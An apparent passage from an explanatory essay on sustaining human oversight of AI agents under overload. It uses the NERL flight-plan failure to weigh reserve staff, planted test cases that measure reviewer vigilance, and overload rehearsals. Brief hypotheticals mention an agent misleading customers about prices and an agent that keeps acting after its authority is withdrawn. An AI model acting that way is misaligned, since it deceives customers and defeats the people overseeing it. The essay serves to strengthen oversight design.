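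Narrowing the agent's authority shortens the queue if the software denies the excess requests instead of escalating them. Requiring a second approver can make the overload worse. If every case needs two of the seven reviewers, the team's capacity falls from 70 cases an hour to 35, so a normal flow of 60 saturates it. To avoid this, the second approver would have to come from outside the team.

Another way to reduce intake is to decide whole classes of cases beforehand. *Law at the Speed of AI* compares this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares and leaves software to carry out the trades. People then see only the cases the rules don't settle. But rules written in advance leave gaps. For example, a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners would not stop an agent from misleading customers about prices.

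The paper also expects software to learn from past decisions. If a person consistently approves one kind of request, the software could propose a rule that allows it automatically. This would save reviewers much repetitive work if they had made those decisions carefully. But if they had spent months approving requests without reading them, nearly every kind of request would appear safe, including dangerous ones. An organisation should test how well its reviewers notice harmful requests before it turns their approvals into permanent rules.

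### Reserve staff

Reserve staff add review capacity, but they cost money even when nothing is wrong. NERL estimated that about 200 additional people, working around the clock in the busiest seven months, could process 80% as many flight plans as the software, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented the whole £75 million to £100 million cost of such a failure at least once every seven to nine years.

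The Civil Aviation Authority's figures since 2011 show two years with exceptional delays from NERL equipment failures, 2013 and 2023. At one failure every ten years, the reserve would cost slightly more than it saved. If the calculation also included lost time worth £100 for each of the 400,000 passengers with a cancelled or seriously delayed flight, the reserve would be worthwhile even if a failure occurred only every 11 to 13 years.

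That is the most favourable case, since staff who can do 80% of the work would not prevent all the disruption. NERL also warned that so much manual entry would lead to more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel accepted that a reserve of this size was not justified, but asked NERL to look for smaller improvements.

A smaller reserve of specialists may be better value. On public holidays, NERL's system experts were on call at home, and on the day of the failure the expert took 90 minutes to reach the site after agreeing to come in. Keeping experts on site at all times would have required 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel suggested having them on site only in summer and at other busy times.

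Reserve staff also need practice. NERL said that its system experts develop their skills by working on projects. A team kept mainly for emergencies would not do that work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping some decisions for people even when software could make them, partly to maintain the skills that oversight requires. This slows daily work somewhat, but the organisation keeps reviewers who still know how to do the work when the software fails.

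### Planted test cases

The other measures are of little use if reviewers approve whatever they see. An organisation can check for this by adding cases with known faults to the queue, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends taking old cases whose correct answer is uncertain, establishing the answer with enough time and resources, and then comparing it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The difference shows which known kinds of failure reviewers are missing.

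Suppose reviewers catch 88% of planted faults when they have plenty of time and 70% when the queue is long. About 80 planted cases in each condition would usually be enough to detect that difference. At six minutes each, the 160 cases would take 16 hours of reviewer time. If the team of seven received one planted case an hour between them, the test would use about 1.4% of their capacity and last 20 eight-hour working days.

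Even this small amount of reviewers' time can be hard to spare during an emergency. Facebook stopped measuring the prevalence of some harmful content in 2020 because it needed its reviewers elsewhere. But these measurements are most useful during an emergency, because managers need to know whether faster reviews are still catching anything.

Planted cases can also make reviewers look better than they are. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so adding harmful cases may make reviewers more alert. If only one real case in 1,000 is harmful, one planted case an hour would greatly outnumber the real harmful ones. Planting fewer cases reduces this effect but makes the test slower. The organisation must also make sure a planted case does no damage if a reviewer approves it. Because someone has to invent or select each planted case, the test can't show how reviewers would handle a kind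 of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Rehearsing an overload

A rehearsal can reveal problems that the staffing figures do not. NERL briefed airlines and airports through a telephone conference that could not handle the number of participants. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel thought realistic testing should have exposed this. It recommended regular rehearsals involving the whole aviation industry, because staff and systems change.

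NERL lost the most time because of the order in which it asked for help. Its engineers followed a procedure that went through one level of support at a time, and they first spoke to the supplier at 12:39. Automatic processing resumed one hour and 48 minutes later. If they had called the supplier at 9:06, when they first contacted an expert at home, and the repair had taken equally long, the software would have been working by 10:54, six minutes before the first flight limits took effect.

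If the supplier had been called earlier, the repair might have taken longer, because the supplier said that the engineers' work before the call had helped it rule out other causes. An earlier call would still have cost almost nothing compared with employing another 200 people. A rehearsal with a fault that only the supplier could fix might have shown that the procedure was too slow.

Software teams can run similar tests on AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends making some agents unavailable, delaying their responses or degrading the outside services they use, then checking whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. Testers could also make human reviewers unavailable for part of a test. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that government departments rehearse withdrawing an agent's authority and measure how long it continues to act. This matters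 because a refusal protects nobody if the agent keeps acting after losing its permission.

A small drill with real cases would be more realistic than a simulation, but it would delay people's cases. If two of the seven reviewers stop work for two hours while 60 cases arrive each hour, the backlog grows by about 20 cases, and the full team then needs roughly two hours to clear it. During that time, managers can see whether the alarm sounds, whether urgent cases still move to the front and whether anyone starts approving cases without reading them. They should run the drill on a quiet day, exclude cases where a short delay could do serious harm and be ready to call the two reviewers back.
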